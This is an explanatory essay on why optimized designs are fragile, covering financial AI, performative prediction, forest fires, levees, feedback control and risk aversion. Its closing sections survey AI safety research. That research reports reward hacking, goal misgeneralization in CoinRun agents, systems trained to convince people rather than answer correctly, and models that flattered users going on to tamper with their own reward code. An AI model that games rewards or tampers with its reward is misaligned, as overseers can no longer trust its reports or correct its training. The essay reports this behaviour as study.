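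Danielsson and Uthemann think AI will suit routine supervision, where data are plentiful and the rules rarely change. They are more doubtful about using it to protect the whole financial system. A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis only about once in 43 years, and each crisis differs in its details. An AI system trained on history would have few examples to learn from, and those examples might not show how firms would respond to the system's own interventions. They connect this problem with Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique.

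In the game-theoretic model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024), AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash. Common data, faster reactions and the incentive to sell when others sell all contribute to this. The usual emergency measure, in which exchanges suspend trading to interrupt a wave of forced sales, may also be harder to apply. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) argues that firms cannot simply switch off AI systems on which their other operations depend, and that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents.

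Official bodies have similar concerns. According to Business Today's *AI could become the next financial shock*, the International Monetary Fund warns that firms with comparable AI systems may buy or sell at the same time and magnify price swings. A European Systemic Risk Board report examines how 11 features of AI interact with the main sources of systemic risk, including many institutions holding the same exposures.

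AI systems do not all behave alike, however. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a mutual fund whose investors were AI agents deciding whether to withdraw their money. Some agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. All of these agents withdrew, even when strong economic fundamentals gave them no reason to. Agents based on large language models never withdrew when fundamentals were strong, but they were unpredictable when fundamentals were middling.

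Anand and colleagues attribute the excessive withdrawals to the hot stove effect, in which a learner who has a bad experience with an option stops trying it and so never discovers that it is usually good. This suggests that firms could sell at the same time because of how their systems learn, even if each system learned from its own experience. But the experiment is a simplified game, and neither it nor the theoretical model measures what AI has done in a real crisis.

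### Why retraining may not find the best choice

A firm can refit an outdated model to new data, but if using the model changes the data again, the firm may have to keep refitting it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical theory of this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

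Performative prediction overlaps with Goodhart's law but does not require anyone to game a measure. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes congested. The drivers cause the congestion by following the prediction honestly.

The theory separates two kinds of choice that are the same when the distribution is fixed. In the notation used here, a stable choice d_S and an optimal choice d_O satisfy:

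d_S minimizes Σₓ Q_{d_S}(x) L(d, x) over all designs d

d_O minimizes Σₓ Q_d(x) L(d, x) over all designs d

A stable design is the best response to the shocks it produces, so a designer who collects new data has no reason to change it. An optimal design has the lowest loss when each design faces the shocks it would produce. The optimal design never does worse than a stable one, but the two may differ.

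Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in the simplest case, and the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX. The forecaster chooses θ and predicts a chance of ½ + θX. The number μ is the coin's original bias, and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence on the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the forecaster ignores the influence, the best choice appears to be θ = μ. The stable choice is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal choice is μ/(1 − 2ε). The results for μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 are:

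| Choice | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the influence | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast matches the coin's probability after the forecast has influenced it. The optimal forecast exaggerates the coin's bias, but it has a lower expected loss because it makes the coin more predictable. A forecaster who ignores this influence expects a loss of 0.21, but the actual loss is only 0.194. A design that changes its own shocks is therefore not always fragile, because the change can reduce its losses.

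If the forecaster keeps retraining on new results, θ goes from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25 without ever reaching the optimal value of 0.33. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable choice if the loss function is smooth and strongly curved, and if small changes in the model affect the data little enough. Under related conditions, the stable and optimal choices are also close together.

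More recently, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning algorithms converges to stability however the model affects the data. These are algorithms whose average loss eventually becomes no worse than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight on the same data. Finding the optimum is usually much harder. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a designer can check stability by testing whether the current model is the best one for the data it produces, but checking optimality requires comparing it with every other model on the data each would produce.

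### Fire suppression

Fire suppression is a physical example of the same problem. Scars in tree rings show that many dry pine forests in the western United States used to burn every few years or decades, mostly in low fires that cleared small trees and dead wood but left large trees alive. Sheep and cattle later ate the grass that carried these fires, and fire crews put out many of the fires that still started. From 1935 the US Forest Service aimed to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. Small trees and dead wood built up in many of these forests, and a fire that escapes the crews in hot, dry and windy weather can climb into the crowns of the large trees and kill them.

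Suppression also changes the mix of fires that escape, even without any extra fuel. Suppose 90 of every 100 fires start in mild weather and 10 in extreme weather, and crews stop 95 percent of the mild ones and half of the extreme ones. On average, 4.5 mild fires and 5 extreme ones escape, so extreme fires make up 10 percent of the fires that start but 53 percent of those that escape. The crews have still halved the number of extreme fires that escape, so the more severe mix is not enough to show that suppression has done harm, and the argument that it has depends on the extra fuel.

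The long-run problem is easiest to see with invented annual losses:

| Policy | Loss when there is little fuel | Loss when there is much fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Put out every fire | 1 | 6 |
| Let small fires burn | 2 | 8 |

Suppose that putting out every fire eventually leaves a forest with a lot of fuel, and that letting small fires burn eventually leaves it with little. A manager who looks only at the present forest will always put out every fire, because doing so gives a lower loss whether fuel is low or high. The loss then settles at 6 as fuel builds up, although letting small fires burn would eventually bring it down to 2. In performative prediction terms, suppression is stable and letting small fires burn is optimal, so the manager could update the fire records every year and never discover the better policy.

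Changing policy would also bring losses at first, because fuel depends on decades of earlier decisions. A manager who starts letting small fires burn in a forest full of fuel faces a loss of 8 before the fuel declines. The original theory of performative prediction leaves out this delay because it assumes that the environment responds only to the current model. Hotter and drier weather has also made fires more severe, so suppression is not the only cause of the change. Suppression has generally added less fuel to forests that naturally burned only once in a century or more.

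### Levees and what stands behind them

A levee can make floods more harmful without changing the river, because people see that the land behind it floods less often and build there. Researchers call this the levee effect, and the geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that flood protection could encourage it. Suppose 100 houses flood in 5 percent of years, an average of 5 houses per year. A new levee reduces the chance to 1 percent and the average to 1 house. If the town then grows to 600 houses, the average rises to 6, and a flood that gets over the levee damages 600 houses instead of 100.

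In this example, the distribution of floods has not changed, unlike those of the wind and the market. Building the levee instead made the designer's loss function L too small, because L counts the damage to 100 houses and 600 now stand behind the levee. Limits on building there would help, but a better flood forecast would not. The higher flood loss does not prove that the levee was a mistake, since the additional residents may value living there and might have faced other risks elsewhere.

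Levees can also change the shock itself. They keep a river off its flood plain, which would otherwise store water. This can raise the flood level upstream or on the opposite bank and send more water downstream. A planner therefore has to consider both effects, and cannot tell from an increase in flood damage alone which one caused it.

Low measured risk can similarly increase financial exposure. Danielsson (2023) argues in *The Illusion of Control* that the usual indicators showed very low risk in 2003, that firms and authorities concluded from this that it was safe to take more, and that such decisions led to the 2008 crisis. The larger bets could worsen the consequences of the initial shock even if they did not make it more likely.

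Whether a design has changed its shocks or only its losses can depend on what the designer counts as a shock. In the example of forced sales, if x is the whole fall in prices, the shared risk rule changes the distribution of x. If x is only the initial fall, the rule leaves that distribution the same and changes the loss that follows. Both descriptions give the same total loss, but the designer has to use one consistently and include the forced sales in either the shock or the loss.

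### Shocks that ignore the design

Earthquakes are the clearest test of the causal reading, because strengthening a building does not change how often or how strongly the ground shakes. People do cause some earthquakes, for example by filling large reservoirs or pumping waste water underground, but these activities do not depend on how the building is designed. Q_d therefore equals Q₀ for every building design, so the stable and optimal choices coincide and the causal part of the gap is zero.

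A building tuned to the wrong earthquakes can fail badly even though its design has no effect on the earthquakes. If shocks A and B in the earlier two-shock example are two kinds of ground shaking, the tuned design's whole gap of 3.2 comes from the forecast. The layout of trees in the toy forest likewise has no effect on where the sparks land. The causal reading therefore cannot explain all fragility of this kind.

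Even when a shock comes from outside, the design may still affect the losses. Danielsson gives the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs and COVID-19 as examples of exogenous risk, but he also lists a pandemic among the shocks that can force prudent institutions to sell together. Although banks' risk models do not affect the disease itself, they may affect the fall in prices after it arrives.

In principle, a researcher could look for a causal effect by comparing the same design at different levels of use. One windmill barely slows the wind, and one bank's risk rule barely moves the market, but 50 windmills, or 100 banks using the same rule, can change the conditions the design assumed. Buildings don't affect earthquakes, so a building tuned to the wrong ones is as likely to collapse if it is the only one of its kind as if it is one of a thousand on similar ground.

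## The case that fragility is a price of performance and not a proxy error

A designer who forecasts the distribution of shocks perfectly, so that P and Q are identical, can still build a system that fails badly under some shocks. Protection takes money or land, or makes the system slower, so a designer with limited resources has to leave some weaknesses in place. In the work of Carlson, Doyle and the engineer David Alderson, the designer accepts fragility to rare shocks in exchange for better performance under common ones.

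Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a particular set of disturbances, so a system can be robust to one set and fragile to another. They count reliability as robustness to failed components and efficiency as robustness to scarce resources, and improving one can reduce the other. An airline with no spare aircraft uses its fleet efficiently, but it has to cancel flights when one breaks down.

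Safeguards can also have gaps. Alderson and Doyle cite the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried a backup flight computer. Both computers ran the same software, including code left over from Ariane 4 that had no use at that stage of the flight. The same error stopped both within moments of each other, and the rocket was lost. Separately written software for the backup might have prevented this, but it would have cost more and could have contained new errors.

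*Complexity and robustness* (2002), also by Carlson and Doyle, claims that robustness and fragility are inevitably linked in highly optimized systems. The toy forest shows how this can happen when protection takes a lot of resources.

### The best size for a patch of trees

The earlier forest examples used a −2/3 rule for patch sizes, which follows from a short calculation. Suppose each site in one part of a large forest receives the spark with the same probability p, and the designer divides that part into square patches of s trees with firebreaks one site wide. A spark in a patch burns all s trees, so the expected loss to fire is ps per site. Each patch has four sides of length √s and shares each side with a neighbour, so the firebreaks take up about 2√s sites per patch, or 2/√s per site. The designer therefore minimizes

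ps + 2/√s

Smaller patches reduce the first term but increase the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative, p − s^(−3/2), equals zero, which gives

s = p^(−2/3)

Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patches are 100 times larger. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* derives the same rule for other patch shapes, and for d dimensions it gives an exponent of −d/(d + 1).

Suppose sparks are common in a small part of a forest and rare in a large part, and the designer knows the probabilities exactly.

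| Part of the forest | Sites | Chance that the spark lands there | Best patch | Sites used for firebreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 900 | 90% | 100 trees | 180 |
| Quiet | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 trees | 2,000 |

The expected fire burns 1,090 trees, and the forest loses about 3,270 trees, or 3.2 percent, to fires and firebreaks together. The best design with equal patches would have about 2,170 trees in each and would lose about 6,500. The tuned forest loses half as much on average, but its largest fire is nearly five times as big. One fire in ten starts in the quiet part, and those fires account for 92 percent of the trees burned.

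The designer could also divide the quiet part into patches of 100 trees. This would use another 18,000 sites for firebreaks but save only 990 trees on average, so a designer who wants the highest average yield keeps the large patches. A better forecast would not change this decision, because the forecast is already correct.

With sparks that follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the same rule produces a power law. The chance that a spark lands where p, the likelihood of a spark, is below a given value is proportional to that value. Since p is proportional to s^(−3/2), the chance of a fire of at least s trees is (s₀/s)^(3/2), where s₀ is the size of the smallest patch. One fire in 1,000 is therefore at least 100 times as large as the smallest. If fire sizes followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the chance of a fire that large would be about 3 in a million billion. The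 power law can't extend beyond the size of the forest, but up to that limit very large fires are a normal result of the best design.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

In the forest, a designer with more money can build more firebreaks. Feedback control has a stricter limit that holds whatever the budget. A feedback controller, such as an autopilot, measures an error and acts to reduce it. Its sensitivity at a given frequency, |S(ω)|, is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90 percent of the error, while a sensitivity above 1 means that feedback makes the error worse. In 1945 the engineer Hendrik Bode published the result that

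∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

Sensitivity below 1 contributes negative area to this integral, so there must be an equal positive area at other frequencies. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the error down at some frequencies raises it at others.

Suppose an engineer cuts sensitivity tenfold for slow disturbances over a band 1 radian per second wide. This creates a negative area of ln 10, or 2.30, between the ln|S| curve and zero. If the controller spreads the matching positive area evenly over the next 4 radians per second, ln|S| averages 0.576 there, so feedback amplifies those disturbances by a factor of 1.78. If only 1 radian per second is available for the positive area, the factor is 10.

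An engineer who knew the disturbances exactly might still accept this amplification. If 90 percent of disturbances are slow and 10 percent fall in the amplified band, the average error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.78, or about 0.27 of what it would be without feedback. Feedback reduces the average error as long as fewer than about 54 percent of disturbances fall in that band.

The integral equals zero only if the system is linear, its properties do not change over time, and it is stable both with and without feedback. The response around the loop must also fall off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, because a loop whose response falls off only as 1/ω can reduce errors at every frequency. Real loops usually meet this last condition, since sensors and motors add their own delays.

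An unstable system has a tighter limit, because the integral is positive. If errors in the uncontrolled system grow as e^t, with t in seconds, the integral equals π. The same tenfold reduction then requires a positive area of 5.44, and spreading it over 4 radians per second gives an amplification of 3.9.

The integral alone doesn't require severe amplification. Spread evenly over 100 radians per second, a positive area of 2.30 would amplify disturbances by only about 2 percent. The amplification becomes severe because real hardware responds well only over a limited range of frequencies, and the designer has to fit the positive area into that range. Bode's result proves that some trade-off is unavoidable for one class of feedback systems. It doesn't apply to forests or supply chains, where a designer can sometimes reduce one weakness without making another worse.

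### Would the designer have chosen differently?

On this view, the test for a tuned design that fails is whether the designer would have chosen the same design knowing the true distribution, Q. If so, the fragility was worth accepting in exchange for the design's performance. If not, at least part of the loss came from the wrong forecast.

The two-shock example shows that a gap between planned and actual expected loss does not by itself settle whether fragility is a proxy error. One design loses 1 under shock A and 9 under shock B, and the other loses 4 under either. Under P, shock B has a probability of 0.1, so the designer prefers the first. If the true probability is 0.3, three times the forecast, the first design's expected loss is 3.4 instead of the planned 1.8, but it is still lower than the second's. The designer would have made the same choice knowing the true probability, as long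 as it was below 0.375.

Write d_P for the best design under P and d_Q for the best design under Q. The gap of the tuned design then splits into two parts:

gap(d_P) = [R_Q(d_P) − R_Q(d_Q)] + [R_Q(d_Q) − R_P(d_P)]

The first bracket is the loss that the true forecast would have avoided. The second is how much harder Q is to protect against than P, even for a designer who knows Q. In the earlier forest with 99 percent of expected sparks in the west, the expected fire rose from 120 trees to 1,120 when the sparks fell evenly. With equal patches and the same length of firebreak, it would have been 270 trees. The wrong forecast therefore accounts for 850 of the 1,000 additional trees lost, and the harder set of shocks accounts for the other 150.

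When patch sizes can vary continuously, a designer who knew Q would almost always choose something slightly different, so the size of the first bracket matters more than whether it is exactly zero. In the forest with a busy and a quiet part, suppose the true chance of a spark in the quiet part is 12 percent instead of 10. The gap is 198 trees, but a designer who knew the true figure would have saved only 12 of them.

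The test is harder to apply after a real disaster. A single fire in the quiet part cannot show whether its chance was 10 or 50 percent, and the designer has a reason to claim afterwards that the risk was worth taking. Plans written before the disaster that state probabilities and losses are better evidence. The test also does not show that the designer knew about the weakness, because someone who never noticed it may still have chosen the design that a fully informed person would have.

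### Average yield as a stand-in for what the owner wants

The test takes the designer's objective as given, but the objective may be the problem. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer argue in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that maximizing average yield leads to disastrously large fires too often, even if the sparks follow P and every firebreak works.

They compare it to gambling. Suppose a gambler has a 60 percent chance of doubling each stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Staking everything every time gives the highest average wealth, about 6.2 times the starting amount after ten rounds, but the gambler has only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left. Staking a fifth of current wealth each time gives an average of about 1.5 times the starting amount, but never leads to ruin.

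To model an owner who cares about large losses, Newman and colleagues replace the share of the forest that survives with a utility function:

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

Here s is the share of the forest that burns. If α = 1, maximizing average utility is the same as maximizing average yield. Lower values of α mean more aversion to risk, and if α is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. With α = −1, for example, losing nothing has a utility of −1, losing half has −2, and losing 99 percent has −100. An owner with this α would rather lose 10 percent of the forest every time than take a 1 percent chance of losing 99 percent of it, even though that choice lowers the average yield from 99 percent to 90 percent.

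The best patch size for such an owner in two dimensions satisfies

p s^(3/2) (1 − s)^(α−1) = λ

where λ depends on how scarce firebreaks are. For small patches, 1 − s is close to 1 and the −2/3 rule still holds. As a patch becomes a large share of the forest, the extra term makes it more costly to leave whole. With α = −3, the best patches in the quiet part of the earlier forest would hold about 8,000 trees instead of 10,000.

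Newman and colleagues call this approach constrained optimization with limited deviations, or COLD. They calculated average yields on a grid of 128 by 128 sites, with sparks that followed a bell curve.

| Owner | α | Average yield |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the highest average yield | 1 | 0.904 |
| Averse to risk | −3 | 0.900 |
| More averse to risk | −5 | 0.888 |

The more cautious owners give up 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points of yield. In return, large fires become much rarer and a fire can no longer destroy the whole forest.

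Making patches somewhat smaller than the best size lowers average yield only slightly, because yield changes little near its peak. At the best size, firebreaks take up twice as many trees as fires are expected to burn. In the quiet part of the earlier forest, the owner loses 2,000 trees to firebreaks and an expected 1,000 to fires. Halving the patches to 5,000 trees raises the firebreak loss to about 2,830 and lowers the expected fire loss to 500. The owner loses about 330 more trees on average, or 0.3 percent of the forest, but the largest fire is half the size. Newman and colleagues note that caution could reduce yield more in other models, for example if firebreaks are expensive.

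This result is awkward for the view that designers simply accept fragility in exchange for performance. For a risk-averse owner, average yield is itself a proxy, and gaining the last fraction of a percentage point of it means accepting much larger fires. A designer who knew Q exactly and maximized average yield would still build the wrong forest for that owner. But average yield is not always a proxy. A company with 1,000 separate forests can withstand the loss of one, so it may want exactly the highest average yield.

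Newman and colleagues also suggest that the cautious design would cope better with errors in firebreaks and with changed sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. They call this a conjecture, do not test it, and note that Carlson and Doyle made a similar one. Their conjecture holds in the forest with a busy and a quiet part. If the spark becomes equally likely to land in either part, the expected fire is about 5,050 trees in the tuned forest and about 4,000 in the cautious one with α = −3.

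But the benefit depends on the size of the patches relative to the forest. Suppose the forest with western and eastern halves has a million trees. Each of its largest patches has 2,140 trees, or about 0.2 percent of the forest, so an owner with α = −3 would make them less than 1 percent smaller. When the sparks move, this owner's forest suffers almost as much as the tuned one, so aversion to large losses can't replace doubt about P.

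### A forest with many owners

Both designs assume that one person plans the whole forest. Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, 2011) point out that power grids and the internet have many owners, each with their own interests. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 sites into equal square plots, with between 1 and 16,384 owners. Each owner maximizes the expected number of surviving trees on their own plot, minus any planting costs, and ignores the damage their trees might spread to others. A computer repeatedly adjusted each owner's layout in response to the others to approximate a Nash equilibrium, in which no owner can do better by changing only their own plot.

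The problem can be seen in a simpler forest, a line of 10,000 sites where planting is free and lightning is equally likely to strike anywhere. A single owner would plant rows of 99 trees with one empty site between them, and on average 98 percent of the sites would still have a tree after the fire. If every site has a different owner, each has little reason to leave their site empty to protect the others. Even in the best equilibrium, the rows are about 5,000 trees long and only about half the trees survive.

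On the square grid, the total result stays fairly close to the best possible for up to about 256 owners, especially if the lightning is spread out. With free planting, the total result falls almost to zero at 4,096 owners. Tree density at first fell as the number of owners grew, though Vorobeychik and colleagues had expected it to rise. Owners built firebreaks around their own plots to keep out fires from badly protected neighbours, and some neighbours shared a firebreak along their common border.

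The placement of these firebreaks depended little on where lightning was likely. With 16 owners, they were already spread almost evenly over the grid. Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the centre of the lightning to random places and found that this reduced performance much less in forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners than in the forest with one owner. For part of this range, the forest performed nearly as well under the assumed lightning as the best design did, and was far less fragile when the lightning pattern changed.

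This experiment doesn't test the conjecture about risk-averse owners, but it complicates the reasoning behind it. As the number of owners grew, large fires became more common under the original lightning distribution, even where the forest became less sensitive to changes in that distribution. A forest can therefore have a heavier tail of losses under P and still be more robust to a change in P. The even, unplanned spread of firebreaks protected these forests from such a change.

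The told-the-truth test also works less well here because there is no single designer to ask. Each owner may have an accurate forecast and make the best choice for their own plot, and most of the forest can still burn. Nobody was responsible for how the whole system performed, so nobody accepted that loss in exchange for its performance.

### How well the theory fits real failures

The forest model underestimates how common large fires are relative to small ones. In the calculation above, the chance of a fire of at least a given size follows a power law with an exponent of 3/2. Newman and colleagues confirmed this exponent in simulations but cite a measured value of 1/2 for real forest fires. Raising the size threshold 100-fold makes fires 1,000 times rarer with the model's exponent, but only 10 times rarer with the measured one.

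Manning, Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* traces the difference to how the models represent protection. The first model treats patch size as varying smoothly across the forest, which makes sense when firebreaks are close together. A second model sorts shocks into separate categories and divides a fixed amount of protection among them. It has the same −2/3 rule for large losses, but counts the resulting events differently and predicts an exponent of 1/2, which agrees well with data on wildfires, power cuts and the sizes of files on the web.

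The second model fits better, but it gives an exponent of 1/2 only if the data contain enough different event sizes to form a nearly continuous range. Manning and colleagues suggest that real records do so because they mix many separately optimized systems, but they leave a full analysis of such mixtures for later work. They also say they know of no clear example that fits the first model. Its exponent may apply to small events where protection is plentiful, but people rarely collect data on those.

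Simkin and Roychowdhury object in *Re-inventing Willis* that HOT produces a power law of losses only because the model assumes other power laws. They also see no reason why the chance of failure should fall steadily along a coordinate, as it does when sparks follow one side of a bell curve. But their own calculation shows that many other distributions of failure probabilities also lead to a power law for large losses, so the model does not need a bell curve, although by their count it still needs two assumed power laws.

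Even a good match would be weak evidence for optimization, because different distributions can look alike in fire records. *Spatial and temporal pattern of wildfires in California from 2000 to 2019* fitted five heavy-tailed distributions to a century of fires, and all five captured the main pattern, although only two, the Pareto and truncated Pareto, are power laws.

Wild forests also have no designer. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* explains that the trade-off in HOT can be a company's choice in a managed forest or an ecological balance between growth and resilience. The ecological version requires evidence that natural processes favour high average yield, which a list of fire sizes cannot provide.

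Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, tested the theory in biology. They took three published models of how cells control their division, varied the models' parameters at random, and measured how strongly each step affected the result. In a model of the checkpoint after DNA damage, 13 of 40 steps accounted for 95 percent of the sensitivity. In the other two models, 29 of 44 steps and 57 of 74 steps accounted for the same share. The most sensitive steps often matched the targets of cancer drugs in trials, and they conclude that the results support HOT.

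All three models are more sensitive to some steps than to others, although in two of them the sensitivity is spread over most of the steps. A network that evolution had never optimized could also have uneven sensitivity. To show that performance requires this fragility, experimenters would have to make a sensitive step more robust and find that the cell then does something else worse.

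## The case for keeping wrong goals and wrong forecasts apart

Suppose one levee designer puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1 percent when the true chance is 5 percent. Another uses the correct 5 percent but counts only damage to buildings and ignores drownings. Both may build the levee too low. The first designer needs better flood records, while the second needs to decide how much a life matters compared with a building. People who want to keep these errors apart argue that calling both of them Goodhart's law hides this difference. They call the first error distribution shift and the second reward misspecification, terms taken from machine learning.

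### How AI researchers draw the line

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where the design process went wrong, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designer rewards only cleaning, the robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If the designer rewards an office free of messes, the robot may disable its own vision so that it finds none. Both failures come from the objective and would occur "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

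A robot with the right objective can still fail if it learned from too little data or the wrong kind. For example, cleaning strategies that work in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Such a robot would behave correctly if its beliefs were correct.

The 2016 scheme of Amodei and colleagues also includes a case in between, in which the designer can recognize good behaviour but can't check it often. The robot should throw away a candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object, so it has to generalize from a few answers. It gets the objective wrong because it has too little data.

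Most taxonomies from 2025 and 2026 keep this distinction, although many now contrast goal misspecification with goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong in new conditions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats either one as enough to produce a misaligned agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also separates them. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the alignment problem into specification and generalization failures to make it easier to work on, but adds that the two often interact and amplify each other.

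*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, borrows two terms from systems engineering. Validation checks whether developers built the right system, and verification checks whether the system meets its specification. The agenda puts reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, under specification and validation, and puts tests in unfamiliar conditions under verification. For example, a self-driving car that learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars.

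Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an incorrect specification from an underspecified one, which fits several goals that agree in training but differ in new situations. It has a separate heading, mistakes, for harm an AI system causes because it lacks a fact about its surroundings, such as by joking about death to a user who is at a funeral. A poor match between training and use can therefore fall under either heading, depending on whether it gave the system a wrong goal or only left it uninformed. The paper also acknowledges that faulty training inputs and faulty model cognition may not be clearly separable. In one experiment it cites, systems that had learned to flatter users occasionally went on to tamper with the code for their own reward, which combines both sources of misalignment.

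A few recent classifications divide failures differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) groups goal misalignment with specification gaming and puts deliberate attempts to escape oversight in a separate category. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the scoring rules are flawed and cases where the rules are reasonable but the agent finds a bug in the environment that lets it bypass the task. Designers usually fix the scoring rules in the first case and the environment in the second. But the paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment together define the task.

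Many researchers separate wrong goals from wrong forecasts, which shows that they find the distinction practical but does not settle whether the two errors work differently. An experiment with a simple video game provides better evidence on that question.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand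 end, generally ignoring the coin.

The reward was correct throughout, but the assumed distribution P contained only levels with the coin on the right. In those levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same score, so searching for the best score under P did not favor either goal, and the result depended on which was easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, such as getting stuck or dying, and from reward misspecification, in which a system scores highly by exploiting a bad reward. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, scored poorly on their reward.

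By this test, the fault in the cobra example was in the bounty, because the breeders collected it in full. When the sparks move in the toy forest, the yield calculated with the designer's own formula falls, so the forest belongs with the coin example. But a forest or a levee has no goal to misgeneralize, so its failure is closer to a capability failure.

To find out what the CoinRun agents had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases the agent went through and kept moving right. The part of the network that estimates future reward assigned high values to the end of the level, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to those estimates.

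They found similar failures in other games. In one, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

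When 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much more likely to go after the coin in the test. This is surprising because the penalty for ignoring the coin was so small. An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 percent of the test levels and the standard agent in 59.13 percent, a difference that could reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about 55 percent of random levels, it loses only about 0.9 percent of the available reward when 2 percent of the training levels are random.

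*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure. It also showed that agents could find coins anywhere in the test levels after training only on levels with the coin somewhere in the rightmost fifth.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduced the problem by seeking out training levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. Seeking out levels with the lowest expected score instead can work badly. Suppose the coin is out of reach in one level, while in another the agent could reach it but runs past. The agent scores zero on both, but only the second level can teach it anything. Only the second level has a regret of 10, because the best possible score there is 10.

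More recent work suggests that agents behave quite systematically outside their training conditions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some in one stage and others in two. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. In about 90 percent of the held-out pairs, a model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the second did not reward them.

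It is harder to generalize about which goal an agent learns. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it relied more on colour. Both experiments used simple games, and neither shows which features a larger system would rely on.

These results make goal misgeneralization hard to fit into a strict split between wrong goals and wrong forecasts. Narrow training conditions cause it, but the resulting agent appears to have the wrong preferences.

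### Rewriting a wrong forecast as a wrong loss

Mathematically, a wrong forecast can be rewritten as a wrong loss. The identity is called a change of measure:

R_Q(d) = Σₓ Q(x) L(d, x) = Σₓ P(x) [Q(x)/P(x)] L(d, x)

Expected loss under the true distribution Q equals expected loss under the assumed distribution P once the designer multiplies each loss by Q(x)/P(x). In the flood example, suppose a flood causes a loss of 100:

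| | Assumed chance | True chance | Multiplier Q/P | Actual loss | Loss needed with the assumed chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 1% | 5% | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| No flood | 99% | 95% | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

If a flood has a true chance of 5 percent and would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss is 5. A designer who wrongly puts the chance at 1 percent would calculate an expected loss of 1, but would get 5 by counting the flood as a loss of 500.

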